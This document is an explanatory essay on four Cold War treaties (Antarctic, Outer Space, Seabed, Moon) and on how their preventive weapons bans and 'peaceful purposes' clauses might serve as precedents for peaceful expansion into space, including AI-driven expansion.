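# Demilitarization treaties for Antarctica, the seabed and outer space as precedents for peaceful expansion

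## The four treaties and the terms needed to compare them

Between 1959 and 1979, states negotiated four treaties that ban some or all weapons from places people had barely reached. The Antarctic Treaty covers the southern continent, the Outer Space Treaty covers space and the bodies in it, the Seabed Arms Control Treaty covers the ocean floor, and the Moon Agreement covers the Moon and the rest of the solar system outside Earth. All four are still in force. During these Cold War years, the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their nuclear arsenals, and each feared that the other would put weapons in new places.

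The four share a starting idea. In its account of the Antarctic Treaty, the Federation of American Scientists gives it as a premise: it is easier to exclude arms from a place than to remove or control them once they are there. The reasoning is simple enough. A state with no missiles on the seabed gives up nothing it owns when it promises not to put any there. None of its war plans depend on them, and an inspector who finds even one has found a violation, whereas a treaty that merely limits numbers obliges him to count. (The same conditions can make the promise cheap for a less encouraging reason, which is that nobody wanted a weapon there in the first place.)

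Dorn's comparison in *Multilateral Arms Control and Disarmament Treaties* gives the premise some support. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 dealt with weapons that states already held, and it provided for a standing international organisation, compulsory criminal laws in each member state and referral to the UN Security Council. The Outer Space Treaty provides for consultation between the parties and very little else. States evidently needed fewer institutions and procedures to agree on an empty place, but having fewer also makes it harder for them to detect violations.

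The idea may now have a new use in AI-driven expansion, meaning the settlement or use of space mainly by advanced AI systems and automated industry. This expansion might soon follow an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that decades of technical progress happen in a few years or less. In that case the Moon, the asteroids and eventually the planets of other stars could go from empty to occupied far faster than Antarctica did, and the period in which states would give up little by accepting a ban could be short. States, or whoever then acts for them, might be able to use that time to keep the new places free of weapons by extending the terms of an old treaty to them. States have tried this several times already, and the record of which terms they managed to carry over is a good part of the evidence on whether it could work.

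### Terms

Militarization is any military use of a place. Governments militarized Earth orbit in the early 1960s, when they began to fly spy satellites. Weaponization is narrower and means putting weapons in the place. A nuclear warhead in orbit would be a clear case. A government can therefore militarize orbit without weaponizing it, for example by photographing a rival's missile silos from space.

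Demilitarization is a ban on all military measures in a place, including bases, manoeuvres, weapons tests and weapons of every kind. Antarctica is the standard example. Soldiers and sailors still go there, because the Antarctic Treaty lets states use military personnel and equipment for research or any other peaceful purpose. A navy ship may supply a research station, for example.

Denuclearization is a ban on nuclear weapons that leaves other military activity lawful. The Seabed Treaty applies such a ban to the ocean floor. According to the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's summary of the treaty, parties undertake not to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction there, nor structures for launching, storing, testing or using them. Weapons of mass destruction are commonly understood to be nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A navy may still lay listening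 devices on the floor of the Atlantic to track submarines.

A preventive ban is an agreement to keep weapons out of a place where no one has yet put them. Older texts call such agreements "nonarmament" treaties. When the Outer Space Treaty opened for signature in 1967, no state had stationed a nuclear weapon in orbit, so its ban on such weapons was preventive. Preventive bans can differ in scope. The Antarctic and seabed bans were both preventive, but the Antarctic ban covers all military activity and the seabed ban covers only weapons of mass destruction.

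The treaties' term "celestial body" means the Moon, a planet, an asteroid or another natural body in space, but not the orbits and empty space around it. The treaties describe permitted use as use for "peaceful purposes", and lawyers disagree on whether that means "non-military" or only "non-aggressive".

### Dates and provisions

The Antarctic Treaty grew out of the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a joint scientific effort in which twelve nations worked on the continent. Seven of them claimed parts of it, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and the United Kingdom overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised no claims but reserved the option of making their own. In May 1958, according to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States invited the other eleven nations to a conference based on three points already settled in informal talks: the legal status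 quo would be maintained, scientific cooperation would continue, and the continent would be used only for peaceful purposes. The conference took about six weeks.

- **1959:** the twelve states sign the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December. It enters into force on 23 June 1961, once all of them have ratified.
- **1967:** the Outer Space Treaty opens for signature on 27 January and enters into force on 10 October.
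- **1971:** the Seabed Arms Control Treaty opens for signature on 11 February. It enters into force on 18 May 1972.
- **1979:** the UN General Assembly adopts the Moon Agreement in December. It enters into force in July 1984. (Some lists, Dorn's among them, enter it twice, once under each year.)

| | Antarctic Treaty | Outer Space Treaty | Seabed Arms Control Treaty | Moon Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
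| **Area covered** | Everything south of 60° South | Outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies | Seabed and subsoil beyond a 12-mile coastal zone | The Moon and the solar system's other bodies except Earth, with orbits around them and flight paths to them |
| **What it bans** | All military measures, including bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests; nuclear explosions; dumping of radioactive waste | Weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on celestial bodies or stationed elsewhere in space; bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests on celestial bodies | Weapons of mass destruction, and structures built to launch, store, test or use them | Force, threats and hostile acts; weapons of mass destruction on or around these bodies; bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests |
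| **Right to inspect** | Observers may go anywhere at any time; flights over the area | Visits to stations on celestial bodies, after notice and on a reciprocal basis; none in orbit | Observation of other states' seabed activities, then consultation | Visits to stations after notice |
| **Rule on ownership** | Freezes existing claims and allows no new ones | No state may claim sovereignty | None; leaves legal positions as they were | Common heritage of mankind: the resources belong to humanity as a whole, under an international regime |
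| **Way out** | No general exit; a party may give two years' notice if an amendment from a review conference fails to take effect | One year's notice | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events that endanger its supreme interests | One year's notice |
| **Parties** | 58 (January 2026) | 118 (October 2025) | 94 (October 2018) | 17 (January 2025) |

The Antarctic figure comes from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2026), which also notes that only 29 of the 58 parties, those with substantial research programmes on the continent, hold the regular meetings that run the treaty. The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space's *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025) lists 116 parties to the Outer Space Treaty at the start of 2025 and 17 to the Moon Agreement. The Dutch Treaty Database's page on the Outer Space Treaty adds Latvia in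 May 2025 and Malaysia in October 2025. Which states have joined matters more here than how many. The United States, Russia and China all belong to the Antarctic, Outer Space and Seabed treaties, and none belongs to the Moon Agreement.

The Outer Space Treaty contains two different bans. The ban for the Moon and other celestial bodies is close to the Antarctic rule, but the ban for orbit covers only weapons of mass destruction, so a state may lawfully keep a conventional weapon there. Anyone who cites the treaty as a precedent for "demilitarized space" has to say which ban they mean, since most military activity in space takes place in orbit, where the rule is weaker.

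The treaties provide for little enforcement. According to Dorn, the Antarctic Treaty calls for "appropriate efforts" by its parties to uphold it, the Seabed Treaty allows complaints to the Security Council, and the Outer Space Treaty has no enforcement provision.

### How each treaty borrowed from the one before

The United States led the Antarctic negotiations, partly because it feared that the Soviet Union might soon put nuclear weapons on the continent, but it did not set out to create a model for other treaties. Musto (2019), in *Antarctic arms control as past precedent*, found that American officials at first justified arms control in Antarctica as an isolated endeavour. The Eisenhower administration liked the continent's isolation because arms control there seemed unlikely to affect wider disarmament talks in either direction. As the strongest nuclear power of the day, the United States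 had good reason to worry that a clause that did it no harm in Antarctica might put it at a serious disadvantage elsewhere.

Other delegations immediately welcomed the treaty as a precedent. *Antarctic Arms Control at 60* (Musto, 2019), a shorter account drawn from the same research, describes the delight of the Argentines, who had done more than anyone to get "peaceful" nuclear explosions banned along with weapons tests. South Africa's delegates hoped the treaty might help free the rest of the world from the threat of war. Herman Phleger, the head of the American delegation, then came to share this view and told Congress that the treaty was a precedent for disarmament, the prohibition of nuclear weapons and the law of space. He expected it to give the United States practical experience of inspection. He also warned that the country would lose credibility if it rejected this treaty while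 still demanding verified arms control everywhere else.

President Eisenhower completed the reversal on 22 September 1960, less than ten months after the signing. In his *Address Before the 15th General Assembly of the United Nations*, Eisenhower (1960) noted that nations had just put Antarctica off limits to military preparations and proposed extending the principle to space. National vested interests had not yet developed there, he argued, and "Barriers to agreement are now lower than they will ever be again." He compared the moment with 1946, when the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy and, in his view, the world missed its chance. The comparison is weaker than he suggested, because the United States had already built and used atomic bombs by then. The 1946 plan was an attempt to control an existing weapon, so its failure shows how hard it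 is to act late but is little guide to how easy it would be to act early.

His proposals were also narrower than the principle he invoked. He proposed banning claims of sovereignty on celestial bodies, "warlike activities" on them, and weapons of mass destruction in orbit, and he called for more scientific cooperation. None of these measures would have prohibited spy satellites. He also wanted the United Nations to verify every space launch in advance, which is the request most plainly missing from the treaty that states signed seven years later.

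The drafters of the Outer Space Treaty had the Antarctic Treaty in mind, and Musto calls the wording of the two treaties' bans on bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests nearly identical. The Outer Space Treaty restricts inspection more. The United States wanted the unrestricted access that observers have in Antarctica, but the Soviet Union argued that the dangers of working in space called for visits to be reciprocal and arranged in advance, and the Soviet position prevailed. The treaties also differ on sovereignty. The Antarctic Treaty froze existing claims, and seven states still maintain theirs. Nobody had a claim on the Moon, so the drafters of the Outer Space Treaty could rule out sovereignty altogether. Guido's *How the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 Influenced the Outer Space Treaty* mistakenly treats this rule as a straight copy, on the ground that the Antarctic Treaty had already barred every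 claim of sovereignty.

The two governments reversed positions in the seabed negotiations. According to the Atomic Archive's *Seabed Treaty (1971)*, President Nixon told his negotiators in March 1969 to look into a seabed ban. He cited the Antarctic and space treaties as models and argued that a third such agreement could prevent an arms race before it began. The Soviet Union then asked for full demilitarization, as in Antarctica, while the United States wanted to ban only nuclear weapons. The Americans argued that the narrower ban would be easier to enforce and would still address the greatest threat, and by Musto's account they won.

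The Moon Agreement took its military clauses largely from the Outer Space Treaty and tightened them, adding a ban on threats and hostile acts. Its common heritage principle came from a separate UN debate over who owns deep seabed minerals. The agreement has the broadest military ban of the space treaties, but as Guido notes, no major spacefaring country has ratified it.

Musto concludes that later agreements drew broad inspiration from the Antarctic Treaty, but that regional differences limited how much of its detail they could adopt. That seems right. Some diplomats and journalists at the time gave the treaty more credit, saying it had built the confidence behind the partial nuclear test ban of 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Both had stronger and more immediate causes, including the Cuban missile crisis. Latin American diplomats, who banned nuclear weapons from an inhabited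 region in 1967, were unimpressed by a precedent from a land of "eternal snow".

The Antarctic model has so far not been applied to the Arctic. People have proposed a northern version since 1959, and a former New Zealand disarmament minister has more recently argued that the Antarctic Treaty contains everything such a zone would need. But Russia and the United States own territory in the Arctic, and their nuclear submarines have patrolled its waters for decades. Musto concludes that Antarctic arms control suits the Arctic badly. The lack of an Arctic treaty is consistent with the premise that weapons are harder to remove than to exclude, but it doesn't prove it, because either sovereignty or the submarines might have been enough to stop a treaty.

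## What "peaceful purposes only" means in Antarctica and on the Moon

The ban on military activity in Antarctica and the similar one for the Moon and other celestial bodies both depend on the word "peaceful", which neither treaty defines. Readers can work out most of its meaning in the Antarctic Treaty from the surrounding text, but the text for the Moon has fewer clues, so lawyers have more room to disagree.

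### Articles I and V of the Antarctic Treaty

Article I of the Antarctic Treaty provides that Antarctica "shall be used for peaceful purposes only" and prohibits "any measures of a military nature" (United Nations, *The Antarctic Treaty*, 1961). Its list of bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests is illustrative, because it is introduced with "inter alia" (among other things) and "such as". A government could not therefore justify storing artillery shells on the ice on the grounds that the list doesn't mention storage.

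The article does not name nuclear weapons. The State Department had advised its negotiators to avoid an express ban on them, reasoning that the general ban already covered such weapons.

The second paragraph of Article I of the Antarctic Treaty allows military personnel and equipment in Antarctica only if they are used for peaceful purposes. Article VII requires states to notify the other parties before bringing any in, so that those parties can compare what their inspectors find with what was declared.

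Article V bans all nuclear explosions in Antarctica, including peaceful ones, and the disposal of radioactive waste there. It doesn't prohibit nuclear power. According to Americas Quarterly's *Argentina, Chile and the Antarctic Treaty That Eased Cold War Tensions*, the United States ran a defective reactor at McMurdo, its largest station, from 1962 to 1972 and contaminated more than 12,000 tons of soil, which it later shipped to California for burial. Under Article V's second paragraph, if all the states with a vote at the treaty's regular meetings join a wider international agreement on nuclear explosions and waste, that agreement's rules will apply in Antarctica too. Those rules could in principle loosen the ban or tighten it.

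The ban has a gap at sea because Article VI preserves every state's rights on the high seas within the treaty area. As Musto points out, the law of the sea allows nuclear transit, so a submarine carrying nuclear missiles may pass through the Southern Ocean. In November 1959, Argentina proposed extending the ban on explosions to those waters, but the United States pressed it to withdraw the proposal.

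### From Hope Bay to the Washington conference

Some of the governments that wrote these articles had already come close to fighting on the continent. On 1 February 1952, an Argentine shore party at Hope Bay, on the Antarctic Peninsula, fired a machine gun over the heads of a British survey team unloading supplies. The Governor of the Falkland Islands, Sir Miles Clifford, telegraphed London that this "presumably constitutes an act of war", as History Today's *A Cold War* recounts. Britain protested to Argentina two days later. In February 1953, the frigate HMS Snipe landed thirteen marines on Deception Island. Royal Marines History's *Raid on Deception Island* reports that they arrested two Argentine seamen who had occupied the British base and took them away by ship.

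These were small incidents between two governments that claimed the same land, and they had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Musto's *Cold Calculations* (2018), a history of the treaty's nuclear clauses, traces the worry about nuclear weapons in Antarctica to 1954, when the science editor of the *New York Times* wrote that the continent would suit nuclear tests because the snow would preserve the evidence for study and Soviet air sampling might not detect an explosion so far away. By the following March, many people in Santiago believed that the United States had built a bomb too powerful to test anywhere else.

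In February 1956, India was the first country to propose a ban on nuclear tests in Antarctica. Nobody had tested or planned to test a nuclear weapon there, but Indian officials feared that an explosion might dislodge the polar ice and stop the monsoon. The United States saw no scientific evidence for this. It also disliked India's wider plan, which would have put the continent under international control and might have set a precedent for other disputed territories. The states with claims in Antarctica also opposed the plan, and India never brought it before the UN General Assembly.

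The International Geophysical Year then brought the Soviet Union onto the continent. Time's *The Antarctic Thaw Over the Ice* reported during the conference that three of the four active Soviet bases stood on land Australia claimed. American officials worried that Soviet personnel would stay after the year ended and build up a military presence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the United States to respond by claiming territory. The State Department replied that claims would offend America's allies without stopping the Soviets, and proposed a treaty that included the Soviet Union. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles sided with his department.

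Dulles said in a National Security Council discussion that everyone agreed there was no likelihood of military use of Antarctica in the immediate future, according to a top-secret record that ICAAD has put online in its collection of nuclear documents. He then compared Antarctica with Alaska, which had also seemed of little advantage when the United States bought it. His remarks fit the less encouraging explanation for preventive bans, that states accept them where they have no present use for weapons. They also show why a government might still want the ban, since Dulles expected Antarctica to gain military value eventually but could not tell when.

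The US State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State*, which accompanied the American delegation's instructions in October 1959, required a rule of peaceful use "which does not exclude the peaceful use of military personnel and equipment". American research in Antarctica depended on the armed forces. The department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Soviet Embassy, Washington, May 11, 1959* records that Paul Daniels, its adviser on Antarctica, had explained this to the Soviet ambassador. Daniels also wanted to widen the clause from scientific work to any peaceful purpose, such as inspection by military personnel. The ambassador called this "new" but did not object.

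At other times, Soviet negotiators had apparently resisted the clause at length, according to *Antarctic Treaty* (1960), a New Zealand newspaper editorial preserved by Papers Past. The editorial was answering American critics who were telling the Senate that the clause might help states evade the ban. These critics seemed to have forgotten that their own government had asked for the clause.

### The argument over peaceful nuclear explosions

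All twelve delegations agreed from the start that Article I would prohibit nuclear weapons tests. On 19 October 1959, four days into the conference, Argentina surprised the others by proposing to prohibit all nuclear explosions, whatever their purpose. Some American scientists at the time had high hopes for peaceful nuclear explosions. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission had set up Project Plowshare to study using them to dig canals, dredge harbours and extract minerals.

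Phleger, the chief American delegate, argued that a ban would restrict the freedom of research that the treaty was meant to protect. He wanted to leave the matter to the nuclear test talks in Geneva. Britain, France and, for the moment, the Soviet Union agreed with him, and Argentina withdrew its text the next day. The other southern delegations kept the question open. Australia pointed out that winds from Antarctica would carry any fallout over millions of its people, although it was letting Britain test nuclear weapons on Australian soil in the same period.

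On 28 October Argentina and Australia offered a compromise that would have allowed non-military explosions after notice and consultation. The United States accepted it. Only the Soviet Union objected, because nobody could technically distinguish a peaceful explosion from a weapons test, so an exception for peaceful explosions would also let in weapons tests. In early November, according to Phleger's *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica*, the Soviet delegates said the exception would undermine Article I and complicate inspection. They would accept only a complete ban or no article at all.

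The objection was sound whatever the Soviet motives were, and it applies to any ban that depends on purpose. An exception for peaceful use is safe only if other states can tell peaceful use from military use. They can usually do so with a supply flight, because they can see what the aircraft unloads. They could not do so with a nuclear explosion, so the delegations had good reason to ban all nuclear explosions regardless of purpose.

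That argument alone did not settle the matter. Argentine officials reported that their public was still alarmed by ARGUS, a series of nuclear explosions the United States had set off high above the South Atlantic in 1958. On 10 November 1959 the Argentine Congress passed a resolution against Antarctic explosions, and the next day its delegation again demanded a permanent ban. The Soviet delegation changed its proposals so often that by 17 November a British delegate considered the deadlock complete. Meanwhile the State Department belatedly realised that the Atomic Energy Commission had never shown any special interest in explosions in Antarctica. Phleger accepted the ban on 24 November, a week before the signing, explaining that he did so "solely for the sake of obtaining a treaty".

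Historians disagree about why the United States first opposed the test ban. Moore (2008) argues that it hoped to reserve the right to conduct nuclear tests. Musto finds in *Cold Calculations* that it wanted only peaceful explosions, and his evidence that no delegation contested the ban on weapons tests at the conference supports his account. The two accounts differ less in practice if the Soviet delegates were right that nobody could tell the two kinds of explosion apart, because a right to conduct peaceful explosions would then have let the United States test weapons too.

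### The same rule on celestial bodies

In June 1966 the United States submitted a draft space treaty that dealt only with celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of outer space. The United States accepted the wider scope, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Outer Space Treaty*. The finished treaty covers all of space, but its strictest military rule, in the second paragraph of Article IV, applies only to the Moon and other celestial bodies.

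The Outer Space Treaty keeps the Antarctic Treaty's list of banned military activities, which includes bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests. It omits the general phrase "any measures of a military nature", so the listed activities are no longer examples of a broader ban. It adds "installations" to the list, which covers unmanned military devices too small to count as bases. It still permits military personnel, but it changes the test for equipment, allowing a state to use whatever is necessary for peaceful exploration. The use of military personnel and equipment was among the last points the two governments settled, in private talks in late 1966.

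Article IV also has no equivalent of Antarctica's ban on all nuclear explosions and radioactive waste disposal, so it would not stop a state from burying reactor waste on the Moon. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 partly fills the gap by forbidding nuclear explosions in outer space, but China has never signed it.

The rule bans testing conventional weapons on the Moon's surface but does not cover orbits, so a state may test them in orbit a hundred kilometres above the Moon unless it is one of the few parties to the Moon Agreement.

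### Non-military or non-aggressive

If "peaceful" means non-military, a state may not use the place for any military purpose, even a defensive one. If it means non-aggressive, a state may use the place for military purposes as long as it does not make the threats or use the force that the UN Charter already forbids. A spy satellite is therefore allowed only under the second meaning.

Blount (2026), in *The Continued Entanglement*, a study of how nuclear weapons shaped space law, finds that "peaceful" briefly meant "non-military" before governments moved towards reading it as "non-aggressive". The United States had taken care to look peaceful in the earlier sense. Four days after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Donald Quarles of the Defense Department told President Eisenhower that the Army could probably have put up a satellite a year or more before, but that the government had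 decided to wait for a civil launch. Blount argues that neither superpower ever meant to give up military uses of space, and that the language of peace made negotiation possible.

The United States has since held to the non-aggressive reading. The Soviet Union argued for a stricter one in 1962, when it asked the UN to condemn intelligence gathering by satellite. It had its own spy satellites by 1963, when it dropped the demand.

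Dore (1982), in *International Law and the Preservation of the Ocean Space and Outer Space*, proposes using the conduct of states as a guide to what such treaties mean. By this method, the non-aggressive reading of "peaceful" has clearly prevailed in orbit, where armed forces use satellites to watch one another, navigate and communicate, and the main spacefaring states all accept the practice.

That doesn't settle the question for the Moon, where a binding article, not just a preamble, requires exclusively peaceful use. Good arguments support the non-military reading there. The drafters took the wording from the Antarctic Treaty, in which "peaceful" plainly excludes military measures. If the word meant only "non-aggressive", the clause would add almost nothing to the UN Charter, which forbids aggression everywhere, and the special permission for military personnel would be unnecessary. But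 the drafters left out the Antarctic Treaty's phrase "any measures of a military nature", so a government can argue that they meant to prohibit only what they listed.

The text seems to favor the non-military reading, but practice has not yet tested it. Ten of the twelve Apollo astronauts who walked on the Moon were serving military officers, which the permission for military personnel allows under either reading. A military rover with a gun that patrolled around a mine, with no base or test firing, for example, would be unlawful if "peaceful" means non-military and arguably lawful if it means non-aggressive.

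### Hard cases

Article I expressly allows military equipment for peaceful purposes, so an air force may fly scientists and fuel to an Antarctic station. Whether officers may run a station is less clear. Argentina's navy operated an air station at Petrel, on Dundee Island, from 1967. The country's Joint Antarctic Command has been rebuilding it since the 2021–22 season as a permanent logistics centre with a longer runway, under a general and then a rear admiral, according to Ámbito's *Argentina participa en encuentro anual sobre Tratado Antártico*. If a military chain of command were enough to make a station a "military base", Petrel would have been unlawful from the start. The better reading is that the classification depends on how a station is used. Petrel would become a military base if Argentina kept combat aircraft there or used the runway to rehearse operations. Other states have to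 keep checking how Argentina uses it, because a runway built for large transport aircraft could later receive other military aircraft.

Satellite ground stations are harder to judge because their military use may leave no trace on the ice. Antarctica is a good site for them because a satellite in polar orbit passes near the pole on every circuit. A dish there may download images that help both a weather service and a navy. A receiver that corrects navigation signals can make positioning more accurate for both a research ship and a missile. Article I provides no test for such mixed uses. One possible test is whether the station would exist without its military customers, and another is whether armed forces control what it collects. Either would distinguish a weather station from a listening post, but an inspector could not apply them by looking at the antenna, because the evidence is in contracts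 and computer systems on another continent.

If a space force ran a research base on the Moon, the ban on military bases and the permission for military personnel would support different answers about whether the base was lawful, as they do at Petrel. Antarctic practice suggests that officers may run the base if its work is scientific. But rights of inspection are weaker on the Moon than in Antarctica, so other governments would have less reason to trust a uniformed crew there. If the base also had a sensor that tracked satellites for the space force, the sensor would probably be a prohibited "military installation" even if the rest of the base was lawful.

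A lunar reactor is lawful in itself, as the McMurdo reactor was, because Article IV prohibits no source of power. An exclusion zone around it is harder to judge. A zone just wide enough to protect visitors from radiation, and open to anyone who arranged a visit, would be a safety measure. It would be harder to justify as one if it extended over nearby ice deposits, or if armed guards or machines enforced it. Armed guards would bring it close to a fortification, and a large zone would also raise the question of whether the state had in effect claimed the land, which Article II of the same treaty forbids. Article IV does not specify how wide such a zone may be.

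### Antarctic disputes in 2025 and 2026

No one can decide cases like these against a party's will. The 29 states with a vote at the Antarctic meetings can adopt a measure only if all those taking part approve. A dispute over the treaty's meaning can go to the International Court of Justice only if every party to the dispute consents. Agreement among the voting states has been hard to get at recent meetings.

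The meeting in Hiroshima in May 2026 did address the reporting on which Article I depends. It adopted a resolution urging governments to "redouble efforts" to use the electronic system for exchanging the information the treaty requires, according to the summary by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. That information includes advance notice of military personnel and equipment. The meeting also welcomed a report on American inspections in January 2026, which covered Australian, Chinese and Indian stations, among others, according to the copy of the summary in "The World and Japan" Database (2026).

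At the Hiroshima meeting, China and Russia blocked special protection for emperor penguins, and the parties failed to agree on giving Canada, Belarus and Turkey a vote, as Jiji Press reported in Adnkronos' *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord* (2026). An annex adopted in 2005 would make whoever causes an environmental emergency in Antarctica liable for it. Around the time of the 2025 meeting in Milan, Daily Maverick's *Antarctic diplomacy in plain English* (2025) reported that the annex was still not in force because nine states, including the United States and China, had yet to approve it.

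The sharpest dispute at Hiroshima arose from Russia's war in Ukraine, outside the treaty area. Ukraine demanded the release of Leonid Pshenichnov, a marine biologist and adviser to its delegation at the Antarctic fisheries commission, whom Russian authorities had detained in Crimea in September 2025. Daily Maverick's *Hiroshima to Hazyview diplomacy cracks* (2026), citing the meeting's preliminary report, says that "many parties" supported the demand. Russia replied that Pshenichnov was also a Russian national and that the authorities were acting lawfully. Ukraine told the newspaper that its support came from European states and their close partners in Asia and the Pacific. The United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa were among those that did not join in the demand.

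None of these disputes was about a military base or a weapon, and two states at war with each other still attend the same meeting. But the same 29 governments would hear a complaint about an antenna or a runway, and the state that owned the facility could block any ruling.

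## Nuclear weapons in orbit

In Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty, only the first paragraph applies to Earth orbit. It bans stationing weapons of mass destruction in space and does not use the word "peaceful". Article IV allows armed forces to do almost anything else in orbit, as the two governments that drafted it intended.

### What the first paragraph bans

Parties undertake "not to place in orbit around the Earth any objects carrying nuclear weapons" or other weapons of mass destruction, not to install such weapons on celestial bodies, and not to station them in outer space "in any other manner". The last ban covers weapons that are neither in Earth orbit nor on a celestial body, such as a warhead orbiting the Moon or the Sun.

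The Outer Space Treaty does not define "place in orbit", "install" or "station". Louisa Handel-Mazzetti, who teaches at the Netherlands Defence Academy, notes in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Nuclear* (2026) that lawyers widely take these terms to require some permanence, and that states do not apply them to a missile merely crossing space. The treaty's wording gives this reading some support. It bans stationing weapons in space "in any other manner", so placing them in orbit and installing them on the Moon are presumably also ways of stationing them, and a warhead twenty minutes from its target is not stationed in the ordinary sense of the word.

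Many nuclear weapons therefore fall outside the paragraph's ban. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) climbs to about 1,300 kilometres, well into space, and may lawfully carry a nuclear warhead there. The Space Review's *FOBS, MOBS, and the reality of the Article IV nuclear weapons prohibition* also places nuclear-armed interceptors outside the ban. The American Spartan missile, part of a defence system that the government announced in September 1967, would have exploded its warhead at about 560 kilometres, but it would have stayed in a launcher on the ground until a war began. A state may also design and build an orbital bomb and store it on the ground. Article IV does not mention using such a bomb, leaving that to the Limited Test Ban Treaty and the UN Charter.

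States have used their freedom to test conventional weapons in orbit. In the 1970s the Soviet Union tested a satellite that manoeuvred close to another to destroy it with a conventional charge. China shot down one of its own weather satellites with a missile in 2007. *The Province of All Mankind* (Buono, 2025), a history of American space diplomacy, recounts that observers looked in the treaty for a rule against this and found none.

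When the US Senate examined the treaty in 1967, officials assured it that spy satellites could keep flying. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, expected the treaty to increase military work in space. He said the United States would need more reconnaissance to check Soviet compliance, and more research on anti-satellite weapons to counter the conventional weapons that both sides could still deploy.

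Some analysts still read the treaty's references to peaceful purposes as a ban on all weapons in space, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*. States have not acted on that reading. PBS News' *Some nations have deployed space weapons. Here's what issues are worrying experts* (2026) states as fact that such weapons are in space and reports that experts want the treaty updated.

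### From Starfish Prime to the treaty

On 8 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. People in Hawaii, nearly 900 miles away, saw an artificial aurora. *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* (Porteous, 2025) reports that the explosion damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit, and that parts of space remained dangerous to spacecraft for five years.

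The radiation lasted so long because the radioactive products of a nuclear explosion release electrons, which the Earth's magnetic field traps in a belt around the planet. A satellite whose orbit crosses the belt receives another dose on each pass. According to *Nuclear weapons in Space* (Stein, 2025), Telstar, the first commercial communications satellite, worked for only eight months before the leftover radiation destroyed its electronics. Soviet designers had meanwhile been planning to arm their own satellite-killer with a nuclear warhead. Soviet scientists studied the effects, concluded that an explosion would disable Soviet satellites along with American ones, and persuaded the designers to use a conventional charge.

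The idea behind the treaty's ban is older than the Starfish Prime test, to which Porteous traces it. The test showed what was at stake, but President Eisenhower had already proposed a verified ban in 1960. An interagency committee under President Kennedy at first unanimously opposed any ban. Defence officials feared that inspectors would get too close to the spy satellites, which were run by an agency whose existence was secret, and the committee doubted that the United States could detect a warhead in orbit.

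Kennedy did not accept this. In July 1962 he asked whether the United States had to insist on inspection in every negotiation, and told officials to find out what the country could detect with its own equipment. According to Porteous, the matter moved quickly once each side learned that the other did not want inspectors either. In September 1963 Igor Usachev, a Soviet diplomat, told Raymond Garthoff of the State Department that Moscow was wary of inspection. Garthoff replied that Washington would not ask for it, and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, soon publicly proposed a ban.

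The UN General Assembly adopted the ban that October as Resolution 1884. The resolution called on states not to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on celestial bodies or elsewhere in space, but it was not legally binding. The treaty's drafters later reused its wording, with little change, in the first paragraph of Article IV.

President Johnson proposed a treaty in May 1966, a few months after a Soviet probe made the first soft landing on the Moon. The two governments submitted their drafts on 16 June. Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the UN, later recalled that the two sides agreed on 80 percent of the content when talks began. The Americans easily accepted the Soviet draft's wider scope, which included Earth orbit, because it "did nothing to interfere with American plans for space", as Buono puts it. The two sides bargained hardest over visits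 to lunar bases and access to satellite-tracking stations. Handel-Mazzetti finds virtually no discussion in the negotiating record of what the ban on weapons in orbit meant.

India wanted to discuss conventional weapons, and its delegation called it "disastrous" that the articles on nuclear weapons did not extend to them. Mongolia objected to the permission for military equipment, which it thought would let weapons in later. Neither objection changed the text. The superpowers had little reason to listen, since both depended on military satellites and each was working on ways to destroy the other's. The Soviet anti-satellite weapon dated from 1960, and the United States was preparing nuclear-armed Thor and Nike Zeus missiles for the same purpose. The ban on orbital bombs interfered with very little, but a ban on conventional weapons in orbit would have interfered with plans like these.

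The treaty did rule out a nuclear-armed missile defence system in orbit, which some American officers wanted. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff had looked for wording that would allow one, and in June 1967 the *New York Times* reported that the Pentagon was planning one. According to The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?*, the State Department concluded that the system would violate the treaty, because the weapons would be in orbit permanently and nobody could tell defensive ones from offensive ones. Soviet delegates had made a similar argument about nuclear explosions in Antarctica. Article IV also names nuclear weapons separately, so a government can't argue that a small defensive warhead falls short of "mass destruction".

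### Does a partial orbit count?

On 25 January 1967, two days before the Soviet ambassador signed the Outer Space Treaty in the White House, the Soviet Union carried out its first fully successful test of a fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS). The weapon was a modified R-36 missile that could put a warhead of two to three megatons into a low orbit and bring it down before it completed one orbit. American warning radars faced north because the shortest route for a Soviet missile came from that direction. A FOBS warhead could instead fly south over Antarctica and approach from behind the radars.

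An object is in orbit when it moves sideways so fast that the ground curves away beneath it as quickly as it falls. For a circular orbit, the required speed is the square root of GM/r, where G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass of the Earth and r is the distance from the Earth's centre. At about 160 kilometres up, where a FOBS warhead would fly, this speed is 7.8 kilometres a second, and a full circuit takes about 88 minutes. By this definition, a warhead can be in orbit without completing a full circuit.

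An ICBM's warhead travels nearly as fast as a FOBS warhead, but its path is part of an ellipse that intersects the Earth, so it comes down without any further push. A FOBS warhead has to fire a retrorocket to slow itself, and if the rocket failed, the warhead would go round the Earth again.

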